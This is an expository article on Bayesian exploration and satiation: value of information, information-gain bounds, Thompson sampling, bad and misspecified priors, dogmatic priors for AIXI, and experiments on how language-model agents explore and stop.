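# Wrong priors and wrong models in Bayesian exploration: stopping too early and never stopping

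## How does a Bayesian explorer decide that it has learned enough?

Bayesian exploration is a method for deciding when to gather more information and when to act on what one already has. The agent, which may be a person, a company running trials or a computer program, assigns a probability to each way the world might be and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It uses them to calculate how much one more observation should improve its later choices. It keeps exploring as long as that improvement is worth the time, money or effort of another observation, and stops when it isn't. This stopping point is called satiation.

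A Bayesian explorer can misjudge when to stop because it can only use its own beliefs to judge whether they need more work. Some errors in its prior or model lead it to stop while it still holds a wrong belief that lowers its payoff (premature satiation). Other errors keep the apparent value of new data high however much data arrives (failed satiation).

### Beliefs and how evidence changes them

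The standard teaching example is a gambler in front of a row of slot machines. In the version described in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017), each machine, or "arm", pays out at random at its own unknown rate, and the gambler can learn about an arm only by pulling it.

For example, suppose an agent has 100 rounds left and chooses one of two arms in each round. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky arm gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The chance of getting 1 is 0.75 if the risky arm is good and 0.25 if it is bad, and the agent does not know which it is.

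"Good" and "bad" together make up the agent's hypothesis class, the set of possible worlds to which it gives any probability at all. The prior is the probability it gives each of them before seeing evidence. Suppose it gives "good" 20% and "bad" 80%. The likelihood is the chance of an observation if a given hypothesis is true, so a payout has likelihood 0.75 under "good" and 0.25 under "bad". The posterior is the agent's belief after the observation, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

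$$P(h\mid o)=\frac{P(o\mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'}P(o\mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Here $h$ is a hypothesis and $o$ an observation. If the first pull pays out, the belief in "good" rises to 0.15/0.35, or about 43%. If it pays nothing, the belief falls to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%. The arithmetic is simpler with odds, since each success multiplies the odds of good against bad by three and each failure divides them by three.

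The agent expects a success with probability 0.35 and a failure with probability 0.65. The average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is 20%, the same as the prior. A Bayesian agent knows that its belief will change but cannot expect it to move in a particular direction on average. Several of the results below depend on this property.

Real applications have far larger hypothesis classes. In *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 1999), each hypothesis is a complete model of an environment, with a probability for every move from one state to another and for every reward. Most earlier methods kept only a single best estimate of such a model. Dearden and colleagues keep a probability distribution over possible models, because a single estimate doesn't show how unsure the agent is, and the agent needs to know that to judge what is worth finding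 out.

### What an observation is worth

At a 20% belief the risky arm pays 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35 on average. The safe arm pays 0.5, so one trial of the risky arm costs 0.15. Whether that is a good purchase depends on the value of information, the improvement in expected payoff from deciding after an observation instead of before it:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_o\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid o]\Big]-\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

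$U(a)$ is the payoff of action $a$. In the first term the agent picks the best action after seeing $o$, and in the second it picks without seeing $o$, so information has value only if it could change the decision. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), which concerns software agents that can check a stored memory before relying on it, gives a short proof that this value disappears if the action is already fixed. If a planner scores a check by how far it lowers the expected loss of that fixed action, the average reduction is exactly zero, for the same reason that the average posterior equals the prior. A planner using that score never checks anything.

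The exact value of an observation is often hard to compute, so Dearden and colleagues start with the value of learning an action's true payoff, which is easier to compute. Let $q_a$ be the unknown long-run payoff of action $a$, let $a_1$ be the action that currently looks best, and let $a_2$ be the runner-up. Learning $q_a$ exactly can help only if an action that looked worse than $a_1$ turns out to be better, or if $a_1$ turns out to be worse than $a_2$.

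$$\mathrm{Gain}_a(q)=\begin{cases} q-\mathbb{E}[q_{a_1}] & \text{if } a\neq a_1 \text{ and } q>\mathbb{E}[q_{a_1}]\\ \mathbb{E}[q_{a_2}]-q & \text{if } a=a_1 \text{ and } q<\mathbb{E}[q_{a_2}]\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The value of perfect information, $\mathrm{VPI}(a)$, is the average of this gain over the agent's current beliefs about $q_a$. The agent takes the action with the largest $\mathbb{E}[q_a]+\mathrm{VPI}(a)$, which weighs the value of information against the payoff it gives up by not taking the action with the highest expected payoff. Once the agent is confident of its estimates, the VPI of every action is close to zero, and the rule reduces to taking the action with the highest expected payoff. The agent has then reached satiation, without a programmed stopping time.

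In the two-arm example, perfect information helps only if the risky arm is good. The agent would then gain an extra 0.25 in each of the 99 rounds after the trial, or 24.75 in all. It gives this a 20% chance, so perfect information is worth 4.95 to it, thirty-three times the 0.15 it expects to lose on a trial. If it thought the risky arm was much less likely to be good, the expected loss would exceed the value of the information.

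A single pull gives much less than perfect information, so the value of perfect information is only an upper limit on what a pull is worth. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) applies the same limit to an agent that reads documents, each at a fixed cost, before making a yes-or-no decision. If perfect information would be worth less than the cost of one more document, the agent can stop without further calculation. If it would be worth more, as with the arms, this comparison doesn't settle whether the agent should continue.

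The information from a single pull of the risky arm has no value, because the agent would return to the safe arm whatever the result. The risky arm becomes the better choice only when the belief in "good" passes 50%, and one success raises it only to 43%. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stops at once, mistakenly. Suppose it instead plans to pull once, pull again only after a success, and switch to the risky arm for good after two successes. It expects two successes with probability 0.1625. They would raise its belief to 69% and the risky arm's expected reward to about 0.596 a round. Averaged over all outcomes, the plan gains 1.53 in reward over the remaining 98 rounds and loses about 0.16 during the trials.

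*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* makes the general point that two checks can be worth making together when neither is worth making alone. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), which covers language-model agents that must decide when to stop calling tools, avoids the mistake of looking only one step ahead. It compares stopping now with every later stopping point, and stopping is right when its payoff is at least as high as the best of theirs. Looking that far ahead takes a lot of computation when there are many arms and many rounds. Dearden and colleagues instead accept an overestimate, since VPI is an upper bound on the one-step value, so their agent will sometimes run a trial that could not have changed its choice.

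### Learning for its own sake

Some explorers do not count payoff at all when they decide what to look at. They count how much they expect to learn. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution $q$ predicts data that come from another distribution $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, define the information gain of an observation as the KL divergence between the agent's belief after it and its belief before it. The expected information gain is the average of this over the observations the agent thinks it might make. It has a second form, as the expected fall in entropy, where entropy $H$ is the standard measure of how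 spread out a belief is:

$$\mathrm{EIG}=\sum_o P(o)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,P(\cdot)\big)=H(\Theta)-\sum_o P(o)\,H(\Theta\mid o)$$

$\Theta$ stands for the unknown hypothesis. A 20% belief in "good" has an entropy of 0.72 bits. A failure would cut the entropy to 0.39 bits, while a success would raise it to 0.99 bits by moving the belief to 43%, closer to an even split. The expected entropy after the pull is 0.60 bits, so the agent expects to gain 0.12 bits. A single observation can leave an agent less certain, even though uncertainty falls on average.

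The same pull had a one-step value of information of zero, so the two measures can differ. Expected information gain counts every change of belief, including changes that no decision depends on. It does not count noise, as Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* for an agent that seeks only information gain. An agent that knows a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss, but it also learns nothing from seeing it.

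Designers have built several stopping rules from this quantity. The survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) covers an agent called BayesExp, which pursues reward until its expected information gain exceeds a threshold, then explores for a period. In *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025), an experimenter weighs information gain against the cost of each experiment and chooses when to end the series. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that explores with a probability proportional to the expected gain, up to a cap.

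### Why the drive runs down

A Bayesian agent never expects free information to lower its expected payoff. Let $a_0$ be the action the agent would take without looking. After any observation $o$ it can still take $a_0$, so the best action after $o$ has an expected payoff at least as high as that of $a_0$ after $o$. Averaged over all observations, the expected payoff of $a_0$ after $o$ equals its expected payoff before looking, so the value of information is zero or more. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) has a general version of this proof.

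Philosophers usually credit the theorem to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson and to unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey. Pettigrew also explains that the theorem requires free and true information, a set of possible reports of which exactly one is correct in any given world, and an agent who updates by Bayes' rule. Das (2023), in *The Value of Biased Information*, constructs cases that break these conditions. In one, a person who is 99% sure that a wall is red goes to look at it, knowing that trick lighting would make a white wall look red too. If "the wall is red" counts as the person's evidence whether the wall is red or white, looking raises their confidence that it is red either way, and gathering such evidence can be a bad idea even when it is free.

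Even where the conditions hold, the theorem is only about the average result of learning. In Pettigrew's example, someone divides their belief equally between sun, wind and rain, which makes staying in their best choice. They correctly learn that it is not raining, so they go out, but it is windy and they would have been better off at home. This is consistent with the theorem, because the person had already taken the chance of such bad luck into account and still expected to gain from learning.

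So a Bayesian agent always has some reason to look, or at least none against it, and only cost can stop it. What makes cost win in the end is that the agent expects to run out of things to learn. Let $O_t$ be the observation in round $t$ and $O_{<t}$ everything before it. Then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{IG}_t]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}I(\Theta;O_t\mid O_{<t})=I(\Theta;O_{1:T})=H(\Theta)-H(\Theta\mid O_{1:T})\le H(\Theta)$$

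Here $\mathrm{IG}_t$ is the information gain in round $t$, and $I$ is mutual information, or expected information gain. The second equality is the chain rule, by which the expected gains from successive observations add up to the expected gain from seeing them all at once. Sun and colleagues prove this step for an agent that chooses its own actions. The third equality is the entropy form of the gain from the previous section. The inequality holds because the remaining entropy cannot be negative when the agent has a list of distinct hypotheses, so the total expected gain cannot exceed the entropy of the prior.

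For the two arms, that total is 0.72 bits. If the agent pulls the risky arm only when it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits, it expects to pull it at most 72 times, however long the game lasts. The value of information shrinks along with the gain, because when payoffs are bounded, an observation that barely changes the agent's beliefs can barely improve its decisions.

The bound holds only if the prior has finite entropy. Sun and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias is initially equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The expected total gain from $T$ tosses then grows like $\log T$, without limit. Even so, the gain from each further toss shrinks towards zero, so any fixed cost per toss eventually exceeds it.

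Exploration gives up reward now and can lead an agent into traps from which it cannot recover, as Leike (2016) points out in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. Designers of AI agents therefore want an agent's curiosity to fade as it is satisfied, so that the agent takes these risks less and less often.

The derivation takes every average under the agent's own beliefs, so the bound limits what the agent expects to learn. An observer who knows the truth might expect something different. Cohen and colleagues use the agent's expectation to bound the real one. The agent's expectation is a weighted sum over its hypotheses, in which the true hypothesis has its prior weight, $w$. For any quantity that cannot be negative, the real expectation is therefore at most the agent's expectation divided by $w$. If the risky arm is in fact good, $w$ is 0.2, and the limit of 72 pulls rises to 361,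 which is still finite. Cohen and colleagues use the same step to prove that their agent's exploration dies away. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) applies the entropy bound to an agent that explores by handing control to a human mentor, and derives a limit on how often it does so. If the hypothesis class does not contain the truth, $w$ is zero and the step gives no limit.

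### Thompson sampling and regret

Some Bayesian explorers don't compute the value of information. In Thompson sampling, proposed in 1933 for allocating patients in clinical trials, the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If the agent assigns a 20% probability to the risky arm being good, it pulls that arm in about one round in five, and less often as failures accumulate.

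Russo and colleagues illustrate Thompson sampling with three arms. After a thousand pulls each, the first two have average payoffs of about 0.6 and 0.4. The third also averages 0.4, but over only a handful of pulls. Thompson sampling picks the arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. It keeps trying the third arm because that arm might still turn out best, and it gives up on the second, which almost certainly won't. A greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the best average, would never try the third arm again. Russo and colleagues also simulated arms with true rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and found that the greedy agent sometimes got stuck on a poor one. Two lucky pulls of the worst arm are enough, because its average then settles at 0.7, which is still above the untried arms' starting estimate of 0.5.

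The usual score for such agents is regret, the payoff lost compared with always taking the truly best action. If the risky arm is good, an agent that stays with the safe arm loses 0.25 a round, or 25 over 100 rounds. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, Russo and Van Roy (2014) prove upper bounds on Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the prior. These bounds are lower when the agent's belief about which action is best has less entropy, meaning that the agent has less to find out.

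That guarantee depends on the same condition as the entropy bound. An agent that believes the risky arm has a 20% chance of being good, and never tries it, has a Bayesian regret of 5. If the agent puts that chance at zero, its Bayesian regret is zero, but it still loses the full 25 when the arm is good.

### Two ways for the beliefs to be wrong

A bad prior includes the true world but gives it, or the evidence for it, far too little weight. For example, an agent might put the chance that an arm is good at one in a million when the arm is in fact good. Enough successes would correct this, because each one triples the odds that the arm is good.

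A misspecified model is a hypothesis class that does not contain the true world. Suppose the risky arm pays out 60% of the time, but the agent has considered only 75% and 25%. No amount of evidence can lead it to believe 60%, because it gave that rate no probability. After 100 pulls with 60 successes and 40 failures, the odds of "good" have risen by a factor of 3²⁰, about 3.5 billion, so the agent is practically certain that the arm pays 75% of the time.

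The agent settles on 75% because that hypothesis has a smaller KL divergence from the true rate of 60%, at 0.08 bits per pull, than the 25% hypothesis, at 0.40. The difference, about 0.32 bits per pull, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for 75% over 25%. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved more generally that, under certain regularity conditions, the posterior concentrates in a limited set of hypotheses as the sample from a fixed source grows. That set depends on the model, the prior and the true source. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for much richer models that belief gathers around the best-fitting wrong models, meaning the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

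The set can contain more than one hypothesis, and Berk gives an example in which belief never settles among them. The same happens with the risky arm if it actually succeeds half the time. "Good" and "bad" then fit equally badly, and each success raises the odds that the arm is good by the same factor that each failure lowers them, so the belief keeps fluctuating forever.

This kind of error can be harmless. If the true rate is 60%, the agent should still pull the arm despite being wrong about it, since 0.6 beats 0.5. The harm depends on whether the best-fitting wrong model leads to a bad action. KL divergence doesn't capture this because it measures only how well a model predicts.

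Berk's result also assumes that data keep arriving from the same source regardless of what the observer believes, but an explorer's data depend on its choices. Once the agent goes back to the safe arm, it gets no more data about the risky one, so its belief about the risky arm stops changing.

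## Can a bad prior end exploration when the truth is among the hypotheses?

Enough data will correct the prior of an agent that only watches, so for such an agent the familiar defence of Bayesian methods holds: the choice of prior matters little. For example, if the agent that gives the risky arm a one-in-a-million chance of being good watches another gambler pull a good arm, its belief that the arm is good passes 50% once successes lead failures by 13, which takes about 26 pulls on average.

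The general condition, called a "grain of truth", is that the prior gives the true world positive probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) states that the agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. This guarantee covers only predictions about what the agent goes on to observe. An agent that always takes the safe arm correctly predicts a reward of 0.5 every round, but never learns what the risky arm would have given.

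### When no trial is worth its cost

Let $b$ be the agent's belief that the risky arm is good, and $T$ the number of rounds left. One trial costs $0.25-0.5b$ in expected reward. Whatever the agent does afterwards, the trial gains it nothing if the arm is bad, and at most 0.25 in each of the other $T-1$ rounds if the arm is good. No plan that starts with a trial can pay for itself if

$$0.25\,(T-1)\,b<0.25-0.5\,b,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad b<\frac{1}{T+1}$$

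With 100 rounds left, the limit is 1/101, or about 1%. An agent whose belief is below it takes the safe arm, learns nothing about the risky one and enters the next round with the same belief. Trying the risky arm is then even less attractive because fewer rounds remain. The agent that began at one in a million therefore never pulls the good arm and loses 25 in reward over the game, although 26 observed pulls would have changed its mind.

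A longer game lowers the limit, to 0.1% with 1,000 rounds left. But if an agent discounts the future, valuing each round at 99% of the one before, the same calculation gives a limit of 1/101 (about 1%) in every round, even if the game never ends.

The real stopping point is higher, because a single pull reveals much less than was assumed in the calculation. Suppose the agent plans to pull until failures outnumber successes. With a bad arm, this takes two pulls and loses 0.5 on average. With a good arm, there is a two-in-three chance that failures never outnumber successes, and the plan gains about 17 on average over 100 rounds. The expected loss and gain balance when the agent believes there is about a 3% chance that the arm is good, which is close to where a perfect planner would stop.

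Bad luck can therefore end exploration even when the prior is reasonable. If the agent starts with a belief of 20%, two initial failures lower it to 2.7%, and the agent gives up. A good arm will push the belief that low about one time in nine, through two early failures or a slightly longer unlucky run. The agent's decision already takes this risk into account. Under its own beliefs, avoiding the risk would lose more reward on average than it would gain.

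Economists call this incomplete learning and found it decades ago in models of pricing. Rothschild (1974) studied a shop that chooses between two prices without knowing how demand depends on price. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it has a positive chance of settling permanently on the worse price. McLennan (1984) showed that this can also happen when the seller can choose any price in a range, because the seller can end up at a price where the competing theories of demand predict the same sales. Easley and Kiefer (1988) studied the general problem of controlling a process with unknown parameters and proved that beliefs converge under broad conditions, but not always to the truth.

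Unlike the gambler at the safe arm, McLennan's seller gets new data every day, but the data don't help determine which hypothesis is true.

### The dogmatic prior

The most extreme example comes from *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), which studies AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal Bayesian agent. AIXI's prior gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate, so the truth is among its hypotheses if the real world is computable. Leike and Hutter nevertheless showed that for almost any routine, they could construct a prior under which AIXI follows that routine and never tests an alternative.

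The construction starts with an ordinary prior of this kind. Let $\xi$ be the mixture of all the environments, weighted by that prior. Then choose any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always stay in the corner", and define one more environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent does what $\pi$ prescribes, $\nu$ produces observations and rewards with exactly the same probabilities as $\xi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives a reward of zero for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell. The new prior mixes the two:

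$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The weights needn't sum to one in this theory, but if we rescale them so that they do, $\nu$ gets $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\xi$ gets $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, and every environment in the original mixture, including the true one, keeps about a hundredth of its old weight.

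Bayes' rule shifts belief toward whichever hypothesis predicted the observations better. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so the ratio of their likelihoods stays at exactly one and the agent is still 99% sure after a million rounds.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of future rewards. If the agent deviates from $\pi$, it gets nothing in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, so deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. If it follows $\pi$, it can expect whatever $\pi$ earns under $\xi$. This proves Leike and Hutter's theorem that as long as the value of continuing with $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$, the action $\pi$ prescribes is the agent's only optimal action.

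The agent may stop following $\pi$ if it expects $\pi$ to earn less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, an agent that expects 2% of the maximum keeps following $\pi$, but one that expects 0.5% may try something else because it has almost nothing to lose.

A single deviation followed by any reward would refute $\nu$, since $\nu$ gives zero probability to reward after a deviation. People can hold beliefs of the same form. If someone takes a useless pill every day, convinced that they would die without it, every healthy day fits their belief.

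Leike later built a version in which each environment has a twin with much more prior weight. The twin behaves identically to the original environment as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but punishes the agent for deviating.

Such an agent can do worse than chance. If it earns a reward of 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it on a policy that gets every third bit right, while random guessing would get half. In a row of slot machines, the prior can keep it for ever on any arm that gives some reward. But Leike and Hutter found that an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because later punishment does not deter it. They also found that the Bayes-optimal agent approaches the best possible performance in fully observed worlds where no mistake is permanent, if its planning horizon grows without limit. This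 fits the two-arm example, where the limit of $1/(T+1)$ falls towards zero as the number of remaining rounds grows.

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) simulates this case. A computable approximation of AIXI started in the corner of a small maze. Its prior made it highly probable, but not certain, that the neighbouring squares were traps where it would lose 5 points per step forever. Waiting in the corner meant losing 1 point per step. The maze had no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation and collected no positive reward.

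Such a prior seems an unlikely choice, and Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but they found no accepted definition of a natural one. AIXI's usual prior gives more weight to environments with short programs, and the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could require that the chosen language be easy to translate into some reference language and back, but then what counts as natural would depend on the reference language. The dogmatic language is also not very remote by this standard, since with $\varepsilon=0.01$ it can run any program of the original language with seven extra bits.

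The objection is stronger against the exact construction than against the general problem. Leike and Hutter attribute the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting its knowledge early, when it still relies heavily on its prior. The lack of exploration then leaves the prior's biases in place. The gambler with a belief below 1% has the same problem, even though that example involves no invented hell. Adding an exploration rule can reduce the problem, but it may lead the agent into real traps.

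### What a poor prior costs Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling has no threshold of belief below which it stops exploring. An agent with a 1% belief in "good" still pulls the risky arm about once in a hundred rounds, so it has a 63% chance of trying the arm at least once in 100 rounds. With any prior above zero, the agent will eventually get some data, so the main concern is how much it loses while it waits.

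Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked this out for two actions and two hypotheses. Let $p$ be the prior probability of the true hypothesis and $T$ the number of rounds. In the worst case the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is small},\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\ \text{ when } p \text{ is close to 1}$$

Their upper bounds assume that no single observation favours one hypothesis over the other by more than a fixed factor, which is three for the arms used here. They also proved lower bounds with the same dependence on $p$ and $T$, so a better analysis could not remove it. A confident prior therefore helps a lot when it is right but does a lot of harm when it is wrong. Lowering $p$ from 50% to 1% multiplies the first expression by about seven.

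The worst case for a poor prior again has a safe arm and a risky arm, but with a narrower gap between them. The safe arm pays out half the time, and the risky arm pays out at a rate of $\tfrac12+\Delta$ or $\tfrac12-\Delta$, where $\Delta=1/\sqrt{8pT}$. If the gap were wide, a few pulls would settle which hypothesis is true, and if it were very narrow, choosing the wrong arm would add almost no regret. For $p=0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the risky arm pays out about 53.5% of the time when it is the better arm. Liu and Li's lower bound on regret in this case is only about 4, out of a possible 354, so their result is much more informative about how losses grow than about how large they are.

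The proof uses the fact that, under Bayesian updating, the inverse of the agent's belief in a true hypothesis stays constant on average. For example, the agent with a 20% belief in "good" starts with an inverse of 5. If the arm is good, a success has probability 0.75 and lowers the inverse to 7/3, while a failure has probability 0.25 and raises it to 13. The average is 0.75 × 7/3 + 0.25 × 13 = 1.75 + 3.25 = 5.

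This limits how far bad luck can lower the agent's belief that the arm is good. A positive quantity that stays at 5 on average has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 100. Since 5 and 100 are the reciprocals of 20% and 1%, an agent that starts at 20% has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to 1% when the arm is good, however it chooses its actions. Bad luck will therefore seldom stop an agent whose prior is well above its stopping point, but the limit doesn't help an agent whose prior is already below that point, because it never starts exploring.

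Liu and Li also compared Thompson sampling with EXP4, an algorithm that weights the advice of competing experts and doesn't use Bayes' rule. If the prior supplies EXP4's starting weights, its worst-case bound depends on $p$ in the same way, apart from logarithmic factors, so the sensitivity isn't limited to Bayesian methods.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, asked how far the reward can fall when the agent uses a slightly wrong prior in place of the right one. They measured the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. If the distance is $\epsilon$, the game lasts $H$ rounds and the average payoffs of the actions differ by at most $B$, then

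$$\text{loss of reward}\le 2H^2 B\,\epsilon$$

One factor of $H$ comes from the probability that the wrong prior changes the agent's behaviour. The two agents' choices can differ in any round, and the probability that they differ at some point in the game is at most $2H\epsilon$. The other factor comes from the size of the loss when they do differ, which can be as large as $BH$. Simchowitz and colleagues also found priors for which the loss does grow in proportion to $H^2\epsilon$, in problems with many more actions than rounds.

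The bound is useful only for very small errors in the prior. In the two-arm game, $H$ is 100 and $B$ is 0.25. Priors of 20% and 1% are 0.19 apart, which gives a bound of 950, but the largest possible loss is only 25. For the bound to guarantee a loss below one unit of reward, the priors would have to differ by less than 0.0002.

The result extends beyond Thompson sampling to any algorithm whose choices change only gradually as its posterior changes, including a version of one-step value of information that works from random samples. It doesn't cover an agent with a sharp threshold, because a tiny change in belief can switch such an agent from trying an arm to never trying it.

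A poor enough prior can make Thompson sampling's losses practically permanent. *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with the same payout rates as the arms here. Each risky arm is equally likely to be good or bad, but the agent's prior assigns it only a $1/T^2$ chance of being good, where $T$ is the number of rounds. In a game of 100 rounds, that is one in 10,000, and the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever pulling a given risky arm. With one safe and one risky arm, the agent loses about 0.125 per round on average. A longer game doesn't reduce this loss, because the prior in the example gets worse as the game gets longer.

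This example is consistent with a standard result, which Cai and colleagues discuss, that Thompson sampling's average regret per round falls to zero under any fixed prior that excludes nothing. That result holds the problem and the prior fixed as the number of rounds grows, whereas the example fixes the number of rounds and then chooses a prior bad enough to ruin performance over that many rounds. Someone who must choose a prior for a game of known length faces the situation in the example. Simchowitz and colleagues make a similar point about a news website, which may have only a few recommendations to make before a new visitor leaves, so it doesn't help that the prior's influence would eventually fade.

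### Priors learned from earlier tasks

An agent that faces many related tasks can use the early ones to learn what arms are usually like, and so estimate its prior instead of guessing it. This is called meta-learning. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the number of tasks needed to bring the prior within $\epsilon$ of the truth grows as $1/\epsilon^2$ in two standard families of problems. Under their bound on lost reward, keeping the loss per task constant as the task length $H$ grows requires an $\epsilon$ of order $1/H^2$, and therefore a number of earlier tasks of order $H^4$.

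They also simulated tasks of ten rounds with six arms, in which the payoffs of the first three arms were highly correlated, as were those of the last three. An agent that learned only the average payoff of each arm levelled off well below an agent that knew the true prior, because an estimated prior can have the right averages and still be wrong about how one arm's payoff predicts another's. An agent that also learned the correlations came close to the agent with the true prior after 5,000 tasks of exploration.

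Cai and colleagues replace the explicit prior with a sequence model, a neural network trained to predict the next item in a series. Theirs predicts whether the next reader will click on a news article, given the headline and the clicks so far. To choose an article, the agent uses the model to simulate a possible future for each one, reader by reader, treating each simulated click as real when predicting the next. It then shows the article that did best in the simulation. If the model's predictions are right, this procedure is exactly Thompson sampling.

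Generating a whole future matters because the next outcome alone doesn't show what the agent could learn. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, but on an unknown side. The agent gives heads a 50% chance on the next toss of either coin. One toss of the second coin reveals how it will always land, while tossing the fair coin teaches the agent nothing about later tosses. An agent that uses only next-outcome predictions treats the two coins alike, and Cai and colleagues found that such agents can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

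With $|\mathcal A|$ actions and $T$ rounds, they prove that the regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|\log|\mathcal A|}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal A|}{2}\,L}$$

The first term is the usual regret from exploring and shrinks as $T$ grows, but the term with $L$ does not shrink. $L$ is the model's excess prediction loss, meaning how much worse it predicts an arm's outcomes, on past data, than a perfect model would. In a simulation with ten arms, an agent with a trained network had nearly the same regret as Thompson sampling with the true prior. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to decisions that depend on who the user is, and its regret bound also depends on the model only through its prediction loss.

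That gives designers something they can measure before they deploy an agent, which a hand-written prior doesn't. But $L$ is an average over tasks like those in the training data. A model can predict well on average and still be badly wrong about a rare type of arm, and Thompson sampling will then rarely try that type. Cai and colleagues call this "screening." It also makes a good prior valuable, because an agent with thousands of articles and limited time has to dismiss most of them without trying them. If the agent wrongly dismisses an article, it gets no clicks that could correct the mistake.

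The training data may have the same gap. Cai and colleagues' basic method assumes a record of outcomes for every past action. If a company's previous system had stopped showing a certain kind of article, the new model would have few recent outcomes to learn from for those articles, and the gap could carry over into its prior.

### Language models as explorers

A large language model can serve as the sequence model without special training. Cai and colleagues suggest prompting it with a description of the option and the outcomes so far, and asking for the next outcome. The agent's prior then comes from assumptions about such options that are implicit in the language model and that nobody has written down. A language model could also be used to generate the list of hypotheses, but that list might omit the true one.

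In most recent experiments, however, the language model makes the choices itself. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) describes a test in which a model delegated work to one of two agents, one better than the other, in each of 50 rounds. The researchers ran each model 30 times. A standard exploration rule called UCB, which gives a bonus to options with few trials, mostly chose the better agent and occasionally checked the other. The language models committed to one agent within the first few rounds and chose it almost every time, and in many runs that agent was the worse one.

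*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports similar behaviour on slot-machine problems with up to five arms. Models often settled early on an inferior arm unless the prompt told them to explore. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), models chose between two arms that both paid out 25% of the time, or between one that paid 75% and one that paid 25%. They explored too little in both cases. Settings that add randomness to a model's output changed how its behaviour looked but not its underlying strategy. Sticking to one of two equal arms doesn't reduce the expected payout, so the equal-arm result is evidence only that the models tend to stick with an arm.

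Training can lower regret and make lock-in more common at the same time. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on slot-machine games of 300 rounds had lower regret than before training but more "suffix failures", in which a model never again chooses the best arm after a given round. Early commitment saves trials in games where the first impression is right, and these savings can outweigh heavy losses in the others, so average regret alone would not reveal the problem.

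The evidence from agents that search for information is more mixed. In an earlier benchmark, SeekBench, trained search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of the runs examined, according to *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write software documentation. But the agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) had the opposite fault and kept searching after judging their own search results useless.

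The same researchers tried to find out what the agents were missing, mainly by testing models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When told it could answer without evidence, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, regardless of what it had found. When told their budget, agents stopped at the deadline. Even when the researchers spelled out the stopping rule, the evidence only partly determined when a model stopped. Qwen2.5-7B gave up after a single useless result without being prompted to.

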